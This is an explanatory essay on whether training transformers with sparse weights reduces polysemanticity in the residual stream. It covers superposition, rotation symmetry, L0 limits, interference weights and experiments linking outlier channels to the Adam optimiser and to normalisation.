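# Whether training transformers with sparse weights reduces polysemanticity in the residual stream

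## Polysemanticity, the residual stream and sparse weights

A unit in a neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The distinction matters most in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what procedure a trained network carries out by studying its internal numbers. When a polysemantic unit is active, a researcher cannot tell which of its concepts activated it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives two examples. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

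Most of today's language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, and polysemantic units are common in them. A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer almost no weight is zero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a proposed remedy, which is to force the vast majority of weights to zero during training, in the hope that a neuron with a few dozen connections will be easier to understand. Whether this also reduces polysemanticity in the residual stream, the vector through which all the layers pass information, is a separate question.

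### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Suppose the list has only four entries, the text is the Python fragment `name = "Ada`, and the model has to predict what follows. The token `Ada` starts out as (1, 0, 0, 0). An attention layer, which moves information between tokens, detects the opening quotation mark and adds (0, 0, 2, 0) to the vector at `Ada`, which becomes (1, 0, 2, 0). The vector then goes through an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one token at a time. One neuron in this layer multiplies the third entry by 0.5 and adds the result, 1, to the second entry. The vector is now (1, 1, 2, 0), and a final matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token.

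That running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the picture of layers that "read" from the stream by a linear projection and "write" to it by addition. If x₀ stands for the starting vectors, then

x₁ = x₀ + Attention(x₀), x₂ = x₁ + MLP(x₁),

and so on up the stack. The stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

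Each entry of the vector is a residual channel, which only adds up the contributions written to it. A neuron sits inside an MLP layer, takes a weighted sum of channels, and applies a nonlinear function (often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero) before writing to the stream. This difference affects whether we should expect individual channels to mean anything. Applying the nonlinear function to each neuron separately makes the neurons a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network treats differently from other directions. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no such axes by design, since one could rotate it, adjust the matrices around it and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

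The residual stream also has to carry the output of many more neurons than it has channels. Its width ranges from hundreds of channels in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels. By the same paper's count, the layers below the midpoint of a 50-layer model contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has channels. Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

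### Features and superposition

A feature is, roughly, something a network represents about its input, but researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean toward the third but admit that it is slightly circular. People who count the concepts in a channel by reading examples are using the second, so they may mistake one feature for several if humans have no name for it.

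Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. The toy model in the same paper shows how it arises. A small network has to squeeze five features, x, into two numbers, h, and then recover all five:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature in the two-dimensional space. Every feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error of x′, counting errors on some features more heavily than others.

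When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

Two features interfere with each other in proportion to the dot product of their directions. For opposite directions of length 1, the product is −1, so an active feature pushes its partner's reading below zero, where the ReLU removes the error. Errors remain only when both features are active, which happens on 4% of inputs at 80% sparsity. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, so each active feature makes its neighbours look faintly active. A small negative bias b can remove this false activation. At 90% sparsity, any given pair is active together on only 1%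 of inputs, so the benefit of storing the extra features outweighs the occasional interference.

Each of the pentagon's two coordinates responds to at least four of the five features at any rotation, because at most one corner can lie at right angles to a given axis. Superposition on this scale therefore makes polysemantic units unavoidable. Polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes, they are not in superposition, yet both coordinates respond to both features.

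### Sparse weights and sparse activations

The sparsity in the toy model belongs to the data: the features are rare. Two other kinds belong to the network.

Weight sparsity means that most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero. The usual measure is L0, the number of nonzero entries. In the four-channel example above, the neuron has one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, where a dense neuron would have four of each. A zero weight removes the connection for every input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's proposal, describes models with as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand.

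Activation sparsity means that most units are inactive on any given input, and the active units change from one input to the next. A network can have sparse activations without sparse weights, and vice versa.

Mixture-of-experts models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token. This makes their activity sparse, but almost all of their weights are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class them as weight-dense. They may still have less superposition than other dense models. The toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues points out that if a neuron takes no compute while its block is idle, a network gains less from using one neuron for several features.

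Researchers tried sparse activations before sparse weights. Bricken and colleagues trained models with increasingly sparse activations, down to a single active unit at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and has to guess among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The example puts no limit on weights, though, and a neuron that responds to both A and B may need a connection for each, which weight sparsity would limit. The example therefore shows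 that eliminating superposition is not enough to eliminate polysemanticity, but it does not settle whether sparse weights would reduce it.

A model can have both kinds of sparsity. The models of Gao and colleagues have sparse weights and a mild limit on activations (one in four nonzero) wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Either kind of sparsity could contribute to any improvement in such a model.

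The main alternative to changing the model is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a dense model's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Some researchers prefer a model whose own units are interpretable, because a circuit built from dictionary features may partly reflect the dictionary rather than the model.

### Concepts per channel and channels per concept

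Gao and colleagues argue that sparse weights discourage a model from distributing one concept over many residual channels, because each neuron can connect to only a few. But a model could use fewer channels per concept and still represent just as many concepts in each channel, in which case polysemanticity would not fall.

Take a stream of four channels and let the letters stand for unrelated concepts, such as "inside a string" or "after an open bracket".

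| Layout | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Concepts per channel | Channels per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B | 2 | 4 |
| Packed | A, B | C, D | E, F | G, H | 2 | 1 |
| One each | A | B | C | D | 1 | 1 |

A training method that changed the smeared layout into the packed one would cut the number of channels per concept from four to one. A diagram of how the model uses concept A would be much smaller, but polysemanticity would not change, because every channel would still carry two unrelated concepts. Going from the packed layout to one concept per channel would halve polysemanticity and leave the number of channels per concept at one.

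The number of channels times the average concepts per channel equals the number of concepts times the average channels per concept, since both products count the same entries in the table. If the numbers of channels and concepts are fixed, the two averages must rise and fall together. The ratio between them changes when a model stores more or fewer concepts, as in the packed layout, which stores eight rather than two, or when the stream gets wider. Sparse training can change both the number of concepts and the width of the stream, so a comparison that does not track them will be hard to interpret.

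Researchers working on disentangled representations, who try to train networks to give each cause of variation in the data its own variable, drew this distinction some years earlier. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) calls a code modular if each dimension conveys information about at most one factor, and compact if each factor occupies only one or a few dimensions. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for both ideas, based on a table of how much each of L code variables contributes to predicting each of K known factors. A variable's disentanglement is 1 − H(P), where P is its contributions rescaled to sum to 1 and H is the entropy with logarithms to base K. The score is 1 if the variable contributes to predicting a single factor and 0 if it contributes equally to all of them. Completeness is calculated the same way for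 one factor across the variables, with base L. The paper reports the two scores separately because they capture distinct criteria.

If all contributions are equal, completeness is 0 for the smeared layout above and 1 for the other two. Disentanglement is 0 for the smeared layout, ⅔ for the packed layout and 1 for the remaining one. It is higher for the packed layout than for the smeared one, even though every channel holds two concepts in both, because two out of eight concepts is a smaller share than two out of two. A plain count of concepts per channel is therefore a safer measure of polysemanticity. The formulas also need a list of the true factors, which the designers of a synthetic dataset have but nobody has for ordinary text.

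A representation that composes independent features can also be mistaken for a single concept spread across several units. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) points out that people call such compositions "distributed". For example, a green square may activate a "green" unit and a "square" unit, both of which are monosemantic.

### What a test would have to measure

The obvious test for polysemanticity, checking whether the inputs that activate a channel most strongly have something in common, is unreliable. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied it to BERT, an older transformer, using coordinates of the 768-number vector its last layer outputs. One coordinate seemed to stand for questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences were about dated historical events, and on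 novels they fitted neither description. Across four collections of text, the coordinates examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random. A pattern in a coordinate's top sentences is therefore little evidence that the coordinate itself is meaningful, unless the pattern is clearer than those found for random directions in the same space.

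A neuron's strongest activations can also mislead because they may show only its main feature. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found many neurons with one primary feature and weaker secondary ones, so the strongest activations looked clean and the weaker ones did not. Bricken and colleagues say a good unit should have a description that fits diverse inputs, and changing the unit's value should affect later layers in a way that agrees with that description.

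Much of the work on sparse transformers measures something other than the number of concepts per channel. Gao and colleagues mainly measure the number of connections in the smallest circuit that performs a task, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights have explanations. Either measure could improve while the number of concepts per channel stayed the same.

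A direct test would compare a sparse and a dense transformer trained on the same text and equally good at predicting it. Experimenters would sample residual channels at a given layer at random from all those that vary, rather than choosing channels that belong to an interpretable circuit. For each channel, they would collect examples across its whole activation range, using both ordinary training text and other kinds of text, count the unrelated concepts, and check the count by intervening on the channel. They would repeat the procedure for random directions, and record how many channels each concept occupies and how many concepts appear in total. The results would show that sparse weights reduce polysemanticity in the residual stream if the sparse model's channels carry fewer concepts than the dense model's, random directions do not show the same drop, and the drop is not just a result of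 the sparse model representing less.

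## What theory predicts when most weights are zero

An ordinary transformer's architecture gives the channels of the residual stream no special status over any other set of perpendicular axes. Setting most of the weights to zero changes that, but a model can still put many concepts in each channel while keeping within a strict limit on its nonzero weights.

### Rotating the residual stream

Let x be the residual stream at one token, a vector of d channels. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix R, works out some result y from Rx, and writes to the stream by adding Wy. Now choose any orthogonal matrix Q, which is a matrix that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that QᵀQ = I. Change the model's matrices as follows:

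- the embedding E, which supplies the starting vectors, becomes QE
- every writing matrix W becomes QW
- every reading matrix R, including the final one that scores the next token, becomes RQᵀ.

The stream now starts at Qx₀ instead of x₀. The first layer computes RQᵀQx₀, which equals Rx₀, so it produces the same y as before. It then adds QWy, and the stream becomes Q(x₀ + Wy), which is the old stream rotated. The same happens at every later layer, until the final matrix undoes the rotation. Every channel has a new value, but the model's output is the same for every input. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves this and uses it to compress models, by rotating the stream so that its least important directions line up with channels and then deleting those channels.

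The proof depends on how the model normalises the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

N(x) = x / √(|x|²/d + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. A rotation does not change |x|, so N(Qx) = QN(x) and the argument goes through. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each channel by its own learned gain, and that step does depend on the axes. The remedy is to fold the gains into the weights, by multiplying each column of the next reading matrix by the matching gain and then dropping the gains. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of all the channels. Ashkboos and colleagues move that subtraction into the writing matrices, which turns the model into an RMSNorm one. Folding does not always work. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that some models normalise a layer's output just before adding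 it to the stream. The gains then act directly on what enters the stream, and a rotation changes the function.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained transformer whose normalisation did not depend on the axes. The rotation changed the loss from about 3.02 nats (units of prediction error) by much less than retraining from a different random start would.

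If nothing favours individual channels over other directions in the residual stream, a concept's direction should be effectively random. Each channel should then hold about 1/√d of its length, where d is the number of channels, or about 2% in a stream of 2,048 channels. Trained transformers do not match this exactly, possibly because the Adam optimiser adjusts each weight separately, but the architecture itself gives no reason to expect meaningful channels.

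### Why a limit on L0 selects a basis

Suppose the stream has two channels and a neuron reads only the first, with weights (1, 0). If the stream is (3, 1), the neuron reads 3. Rotating by 45 degrees turns the stream into (1.41, 2.83) and the neuron's weights into (0.71, 0.71). The neuron still reads 3, but it needs two nonzero weights instead of one. With 2,048 channels, a typical rotation would raise the number of nonzero weights from one to 2,048.

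In a dense model this makes no difference, because nearly all the weights are nonzero before and after the rotation. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, doesn't favour either version, since the squares of the neuron's weights add up to 1 in both. A limit on L0 does favour some versions, because only a few of the rotated versions of a sparse model stay within the limit, even though they all compute exactly the same function. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) makes the same point about sparse codes in general: the units along which a code is sparse form a privileged frame, and rotating away from them gives a denser representation of the same information.

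The limit also rules out any function that has no sparse version in any basis. A sparse model may therefore compute a different function from a dense model, rather than the same function in a basis that is easier to interpret.

The symmetries that remain are signed permutations, which reorder the channels and flip some of their signs. They are the only rotations and reflections that never add nonzero entries to any vector, because such a transformation must send each channel's axis to a vector with a single nonzero entry. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that in ordinary models they are also the only rotations and reflections available if one leaves the RMSNorm gains in place and no two channels have the same gains throughout the model. When he applied permitted changes to seven models, including LayerNorm models whose channels he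 only reordered, their output scores moved by at most about 0.0001. Flipping the signs of individual channels in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved its output scores by more than 100.

Channel 17 in one model may thus be the negative of channel 203 in another, but reordering channels or flipping their signs doesn't change the number of concepts in each one.

Two channels can be rotated into each other without adding any nonzero weights if every matrix row or column that uses either channel uses both. The limit on L0 therefore distinguishes individual channels only to the extent that different parts of the model use different channels.

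The choice of normalisation also matters. Gao and colleagues used RMSNorm in their sparse models so that zero would have a special meaning in the residual stream, and because they could fold its gains into the weights without changing L0. A zero weight multiplied by a gain stays zero. Folding in LayerNorm's mean subtraction can make zero weights nonzero. In a four-channel stream, for example, it would turn a writing column of (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

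Their models limit activations by keeping only the largest values at each read and write. Which values are largest depends on the choice of axes, so this limit would privilege the channels even if the weights were dense.

### How channels can still carry several concepts

It only makes sense to ask whether a unit is interpretable if the basis is privileged. But a privileged basis does not guarantee that features will line up with the axes, as Elhage and colleagues stress in their toy-model paper. Even if they do, more than one feature may share an axis.

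Sharing a channel takes the fewest weights when two concepts have opposite directions, as the pairs of features did in the toy model. If concept A raises channel 1 and concept B lowers it, a ReLU neuron with weight 1 responds only to A, and a ReLU neuron with weight −1 responds only to B. Each neuron needs only one weight, as it would if the channel held only its concept. So 2,048 channels could hold 4,096 concepts without adding weights to the neurons that read them.

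With two weights per reader, a model could represent far more concepts by assigning one to each of the 2,048 × 2,047 / 2 = 2,096,128 pairs of channels. Each channel belongs to 2,047 pairs, so a model that used every pair would have two channels per concept and 2,047 concepts per channel.

Suppose concept A adds 1 to channels 1 and 2, and concept B adds 1 to channels 2 and 3. A neuron that reads A could distinguish it from B by averaging channels 1 and 2, with a weight of 0.5 on each.

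| Active concepts | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | A's reader | After a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The threshold, a bias of −0.75 followed by a ReLU, removes the interference from B alone, so the neuron responds only when A is present, even though channel 2 is polysemantic.

The scheme fails when several overlapping concepts occur together. If a third concept, C, uses channels 1 and 4, then B and C together put 1 on both of A's channels, which gives A's reader the same input as A itself. How often this happens depends on how many concepts share each channel and how rare they are. Suppose each channel carries ten concepts, for a total of 10,240, five times the number of channels. Eighteen other concepts then share a channel with A, and any two of them together will set off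 A's reader. If each concept occurs independently on one token in 1,000, false alarms occur on about 0.015% of tokens, compared with 0.1% for A itself, and that error rate may well be tolerable. If each concept occurs on one token in 100, false alarms occur on about 1.4% of tokens and outnumber the real occurrences of A. Pair-coding is therefore useful only for rare concepts, but many concepts in ordinary text are rare.

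Researchers have described codes of this kind for neurons, though not for residual channels. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) first built a network by hand that detects pairs of inputs, using two neurons for each pair and letting some of the codes overlap. They then trained a 16-neuron network to detect whether any of eight pairs was present. The network learned overlapping codes even though it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. One pair used six neurons, and one neuron responded to four different pairs. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds overlapping solutions because they far outnumber separate ones. But their network was dense, so there was no penalty for the extra weights in a six-neuron code. A limit on L0 would discourage codes that long, but a two-neuron code would still need few nonzero weights.

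*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) also gives a theoretical result in which the weights themselves are sparse. Its network receives m on-off features and has to compute whether both features in each pair are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The paper's construction instead connects each neuron to a small random fraction of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron activates when at least two of those inputs are on. Each pair is checked by averaging all the neurons connected to both of its members. Other active inputs cause some error, but the averaging keeps it small if few inputs are on at once.

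The number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of log m. The fraction of nonzero weights shrinks as m grows, yet each neuron helps detect a great many pairs. Extreme weight sparsity is therefore compatible with extreme polysemanticity, at least for on-off features and very large m. The result shows that such networks exist, not that training would find them. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) provides a little evidence that training might find them. It describes a small trained network that learned a similar code, although the match is not exact because that network computes continuous values.

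### The weight budget

An MLP layer with 8,192 neurons that reads from 2,048 channels has a reading matrix with 16,777,216 entries. If one in 100 is nonzero, 167,772 connections are left, an average of about 20 per neuron and 82 per channel.

Having only 20 weights per neuron strongly favors concepts that use few channels. To read a concept spread evenly over all 2,048 channels, a neuron would need 2,048 weights, and 82 such neurons would use up all the nonzero weights in the matrix. A neuron with 20 weights can read 20 concepts that use one channel each, or ten that use two. It could also read a few channels of a widely spread concept, but its estimate would be noisier.

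The 82 connections per channel constrain the number of concepts per channel much less. The neurons connected to a channel can use it for different concepts. If it carried ten concepts, about eight neurons could read each one.

Widening the model without adding nonzero weights reduces the need to share neurons and channels. If the stream and the MLP layer both double in width, the matrix has four times as many entries, but the same 167,772 connections now average ten per neuron and 41 per channel. Gao and colleagues note that the larger model is strictly more expressive, because its nonzero weights can go in more places. Specifying which weights are nonzero takes roughly L0 × log N bits, where N is the total number of weights, so quadrupling N adds about two bits for each nonzero weight.

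*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much sparse weights could reduce the sharing of neurons between features. In its model, each feature depends on k inputs, and a neuron can mix up two features only if it is connected to all 2k of their inputs. If r fully connected neurons are replaced with αr neurons, each connected to a random 1/α of the inputs, the total number of weights stays the same. Each neuron is then connected to all 2k inputs with a probability of about (1/α)²ᵏ. Because there are also α times as many neurons, the expected number that could mix up the two features falls by a factor of about α²ᵏ⁻¹. For features with four inputs each, doubling the number of neurons reduces this expected number by a factor of about 128.

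However, a sparsely connected neuron may also miss some of the inputs of a feature it should detect. By the same paper's approximation, a network with eight such features needs about 82 half-connected neurons for a 95% chance that every feature has at least one neuron connected to all four of its inputs. The calculation counts only the opportunities for sharing, not how many of them a trained network would use, and it assumes that the number of features stays fixed.

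That last assumption may well fail for a language model. Text contains a huge number of concepts, and a model with more channels could use them to store concepts it had no room for before, instead of separating those it already had. Gao and colleagues suggest that some superposition over groups of a few units may be fundamentally advantageous, but also that it might disappear in a wide enough model, perhaps one with millions of units instead of thousands.

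### Interference weights

Superposition affects the connections between features as well as what each channel represents. Suppose researchers had found a perfect set of features for a model, each with one clear meaning. They could calculate how strongly any earlier feature influences any later one through the stream by taking the dot product of the direction the earlier one writes to and the direction the later one reads from. The results are called virtual weights, and some of them would be artifacts of fitting many features into a limited number of dimensions.

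The five-feature toy model from the previous section shows why. Its task is to copy each feature to itself, so the ideal virtual weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. But the features pass through only two dimensions, so the matrix of virtual weights, WᵀW, has rank at most 2 and cannot match the ideal matrix, which has rank 5. With the features at the corners of a pentagon, each has unwanted weights of about 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two.

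Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They consider defining them either as the difference between the observed weights and the weights the model would ideally have, or as individual weights whose removal leaves the loss the same or lowers it. They trained toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions and compared two that started from different random seeds. The useful weights were large and positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

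In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that useful and interference weights overlapped in size, which makes it hard to discard the interference weights by size alone. They describe the work as very preliminary, but a follow-up found the same problem in a real but tiny language model.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 256 channels and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features and calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. In one example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Badly chosen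 features cannot explain this weight, because it connects two tokens. The likely cause is that thousands of tokens have to share 256 channels.

Most of the virtual weights had little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model had parameters, made performance much worse. In a random sample, nearly half the weights helped the model at least slightly. This suggests that removing interference from a dense model after training does not leave a sparse one, at least with this choice of features.

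With sparse weights, a virtual weight between two neurons can be nonzero only if one writes to a channel that the other reads. If a neuron in the example above also writes to about 20 channels, and 82 neurons in the next MLP layer read each channel, it can directly influence at most about 1,700 of that layer's 8,192 neurons, compared with essentially all of them in a dense model. Weight sparsity could remove about four fifths of these connections, and much of the interference they cause, without making any channel monosemantic. Some interference would remain wherever channels were shared. In the pair-coding example, B's writer has a virtual weight of 0.5 to A's reader through channel 2.

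### Three predictions

In a weight-sparse transformer, concepts should line up with individual channels of the residual stream. Single channels should therefore be more interpretable than random directions in the same stream, and by a wider margin than in a dense model. The wider margin could be attributed to sparse weights only if both models were trained with the same optimiser and the same limits on activations.

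**Each concept should occupy fewer channels.** This follows most directly from each neuron having few nonzero weights. The effect should grow as the L0 limit gets stricter at a fixed width.

**Theory alone does not determine whether sparse weights reduce polysemanticity.** The number of concepts per channel should fall if the model is wide enough to give most of its concepts separate channels and uses the extra width to do so. If the model stores more concepts instead, the number per channel could stay the same or even rise.

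## Experiments on whether ordinary transformers have a privileged basis

Because of the rotation symmetry, nothing in an ordinary transformer's architecture should make one residual channel very different from another. But in trained transformers, a few channels carry far larger values than the rest. Experiments have traced much of this effect to the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training. Experiments on the size of these values don't show whether each channel carries a single concept, because a channel can have unusually large values without having a readable meaning.

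### Outlier channels and kurtosis

Tim Dettmers reported that some residual channels in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other channel's. Elhage and colleagues looked for such outliers in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual channels. They counted a channel as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6 on any token in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier channels.

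The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. For the d channels x₁, …, x_d of the stream at one token, with average μ, it is

κ = [(1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)⁴] / [(1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²]².

If every feature points in a random direction, κ should be about 3. One can draw a random direction by taking d independent values from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and rescaling the vector to length 1. The stream is a sum of active features, so each channel is a weighted sum of Gaussian values, which is itself Gaussian. The average fourth power of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance σ² is 3σ⁴, and dividing by the squared variance, σ⁴, leaves 3. Some studies report excess kurtosis, which is κ minus 3, so random directions score about 0.

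A single channel can greatly increase κ. Suppose 1,279 channels hold random Gaussian values with variance 1, and the last channel holds 20. The average squared value rises only from 1 to about 1.3, but the average fourth power rises from 3 to about 128, so κ rises from 3 to about 74.

In the 200-million-parameter model, kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values were tied to the model's own axes. However, a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary, because a model with one feature per channel would also have a kurtosis of 3 if the features' values followed a Gaussian distribution.

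### Tests of normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the privileged basis, because its mean subtraction and per-channel gains depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has no mean subtraction and uses one gain for all channels. The new model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

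Rounding was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate channels. As the previous section described, rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, but rounding could still have affected the gradients during training. To test this, the same researchers trained two models with random rotations built in.

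The first was a "shared rotation" model, which applied one fixed random rotation every time a layer read from the stream and the reverse rotation every time a layer wrote to it. The layers' weights therefore all used the same set of axes, which differed from the stream's. The second was an "independent rotations" model, in which every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers used the same axes. Both models could represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary transformer and trained essentially as well.

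In both models, the kurtosis of the stream itself was almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared when the researchers measured the activations in the layers' axes. The outliers were aligned with the axes in which the model stored its weights, rather than those in which it added up the layers' contributions. This is strong evidence against rounding in the stream as the cause. The independent-rotations model had only slightly heavy tails, mainly in the early layers, so the outliers seem to require many layers that use the same axes.

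Both models performed well, which also shows that a transformer of this size does not need a privileged residual basis. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the alignment is probably a side effect of training. They suspected the Adam optimiser but did not train a model without it.

### Adam and the other causes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, g, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

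−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Each weight therefore gets its own step size, and this makes the result depend on the axes.

Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. SGD moves them in the ratio 3 to 1. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so it moves both weights equally. If we rotate the axes so that the whole gradient lies along the first one, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0). SGD takes the same step as before, expressed in the new axes, but Adam's step changes direction and now lies along the gradient.

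In 2024, two researchers compared Adam with SGD by training a 12-million-parameter transformer on synthetic children's stories. With Adam, the model's excess kurtosis rose above 100. It stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum, which averages recent gradients but does not rescale each weight's update separately. The SGD model needed about 16 times as many steps, but both models reached the same loss, so undertraining cannot explain the difference.

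In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed an optimiser, OrthoAdam, to keep Adam's speed without its dependence on the axes. OrthoAdam applies a fixed random rotation to the gradients, does Adam's calculations in the rotated axes, and rotates the resulting step back. They trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters and reported kurtosis on the scale where a Gaussian distribution has a value of 3.

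| Optimiser | Gains in normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One for all channels | Modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One for all channels | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | One for all channels | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | One for all channels | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
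| OrthoAdam | One for all channels | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all channels | Standard | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One per channel (RMSNorm) | Modified | 381 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | One per channel (LayerNorm) | Modified | 188 | 26.6 |

The first five rows support the view that Adam causes the outliers. RMSProp, which also rescales each weight separately, produced them too, while OrthoAdam removed them with almost no increase in perplexity.

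The last three rows show that Adam is not the only cause. With a separate gain for each channel, outliers returned even under OrthoAdam. This is consistent with the LayerNorm test by Elhage and colleagues, who removed the separate gains but kept Adam. Either Adam or separate gains seems to be enough to produce outliers, and an ordinary transformer usually has both.

The softmax function contributes differently, by making each attention head's weights over earlier tokens add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to attend to must still attend to something, usually the first token. The modified version lets the weights add up to less than 1. In a longer training run, Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately. OrthoAdam with the standard softmax left a kurtosis of 446 there and 20 at the other tokens, compared with 515 and 142 for Adam. The standard softmax therefore adds kurtosis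 mostly at the first token.

Normalisation also contributes to outliers. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found outliers with every type of normalisation they tried, including one with no learned gains. They then built a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable. At 1.2 billion parameters, it matched the ordinary model's perplexity of 13.9, and its kurtosis rose to only about 20, even though they trained it with a version of Adam.

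The figure of 20 is not comparable with those above because it uses a third convention. He and colleagues calculate the root-mean-square size of each channel over many inputs, then divide the average fourth power of these sizes by the square of their average second power, without subtracting a mean. The result is 1 if all channels are equally large and d, the number of channels, if one channel dominates completely. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, they also found fewer outliers with optimisers that rescale combinations of weights instead of each weight separately.

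*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) examines Adam's dependence on the axes without measuring outlier channels. Its experiments rotated the gradients before giving them to Adam and rotated Adam's steps back, much as OrthoAdam does, but varied which weights were mixed together. Mixing weights from the whole model slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16%. Mixing only the weights leading into the same neuron did not slow it, and rotations calculated from the gradients made training faster than in the standard axes.

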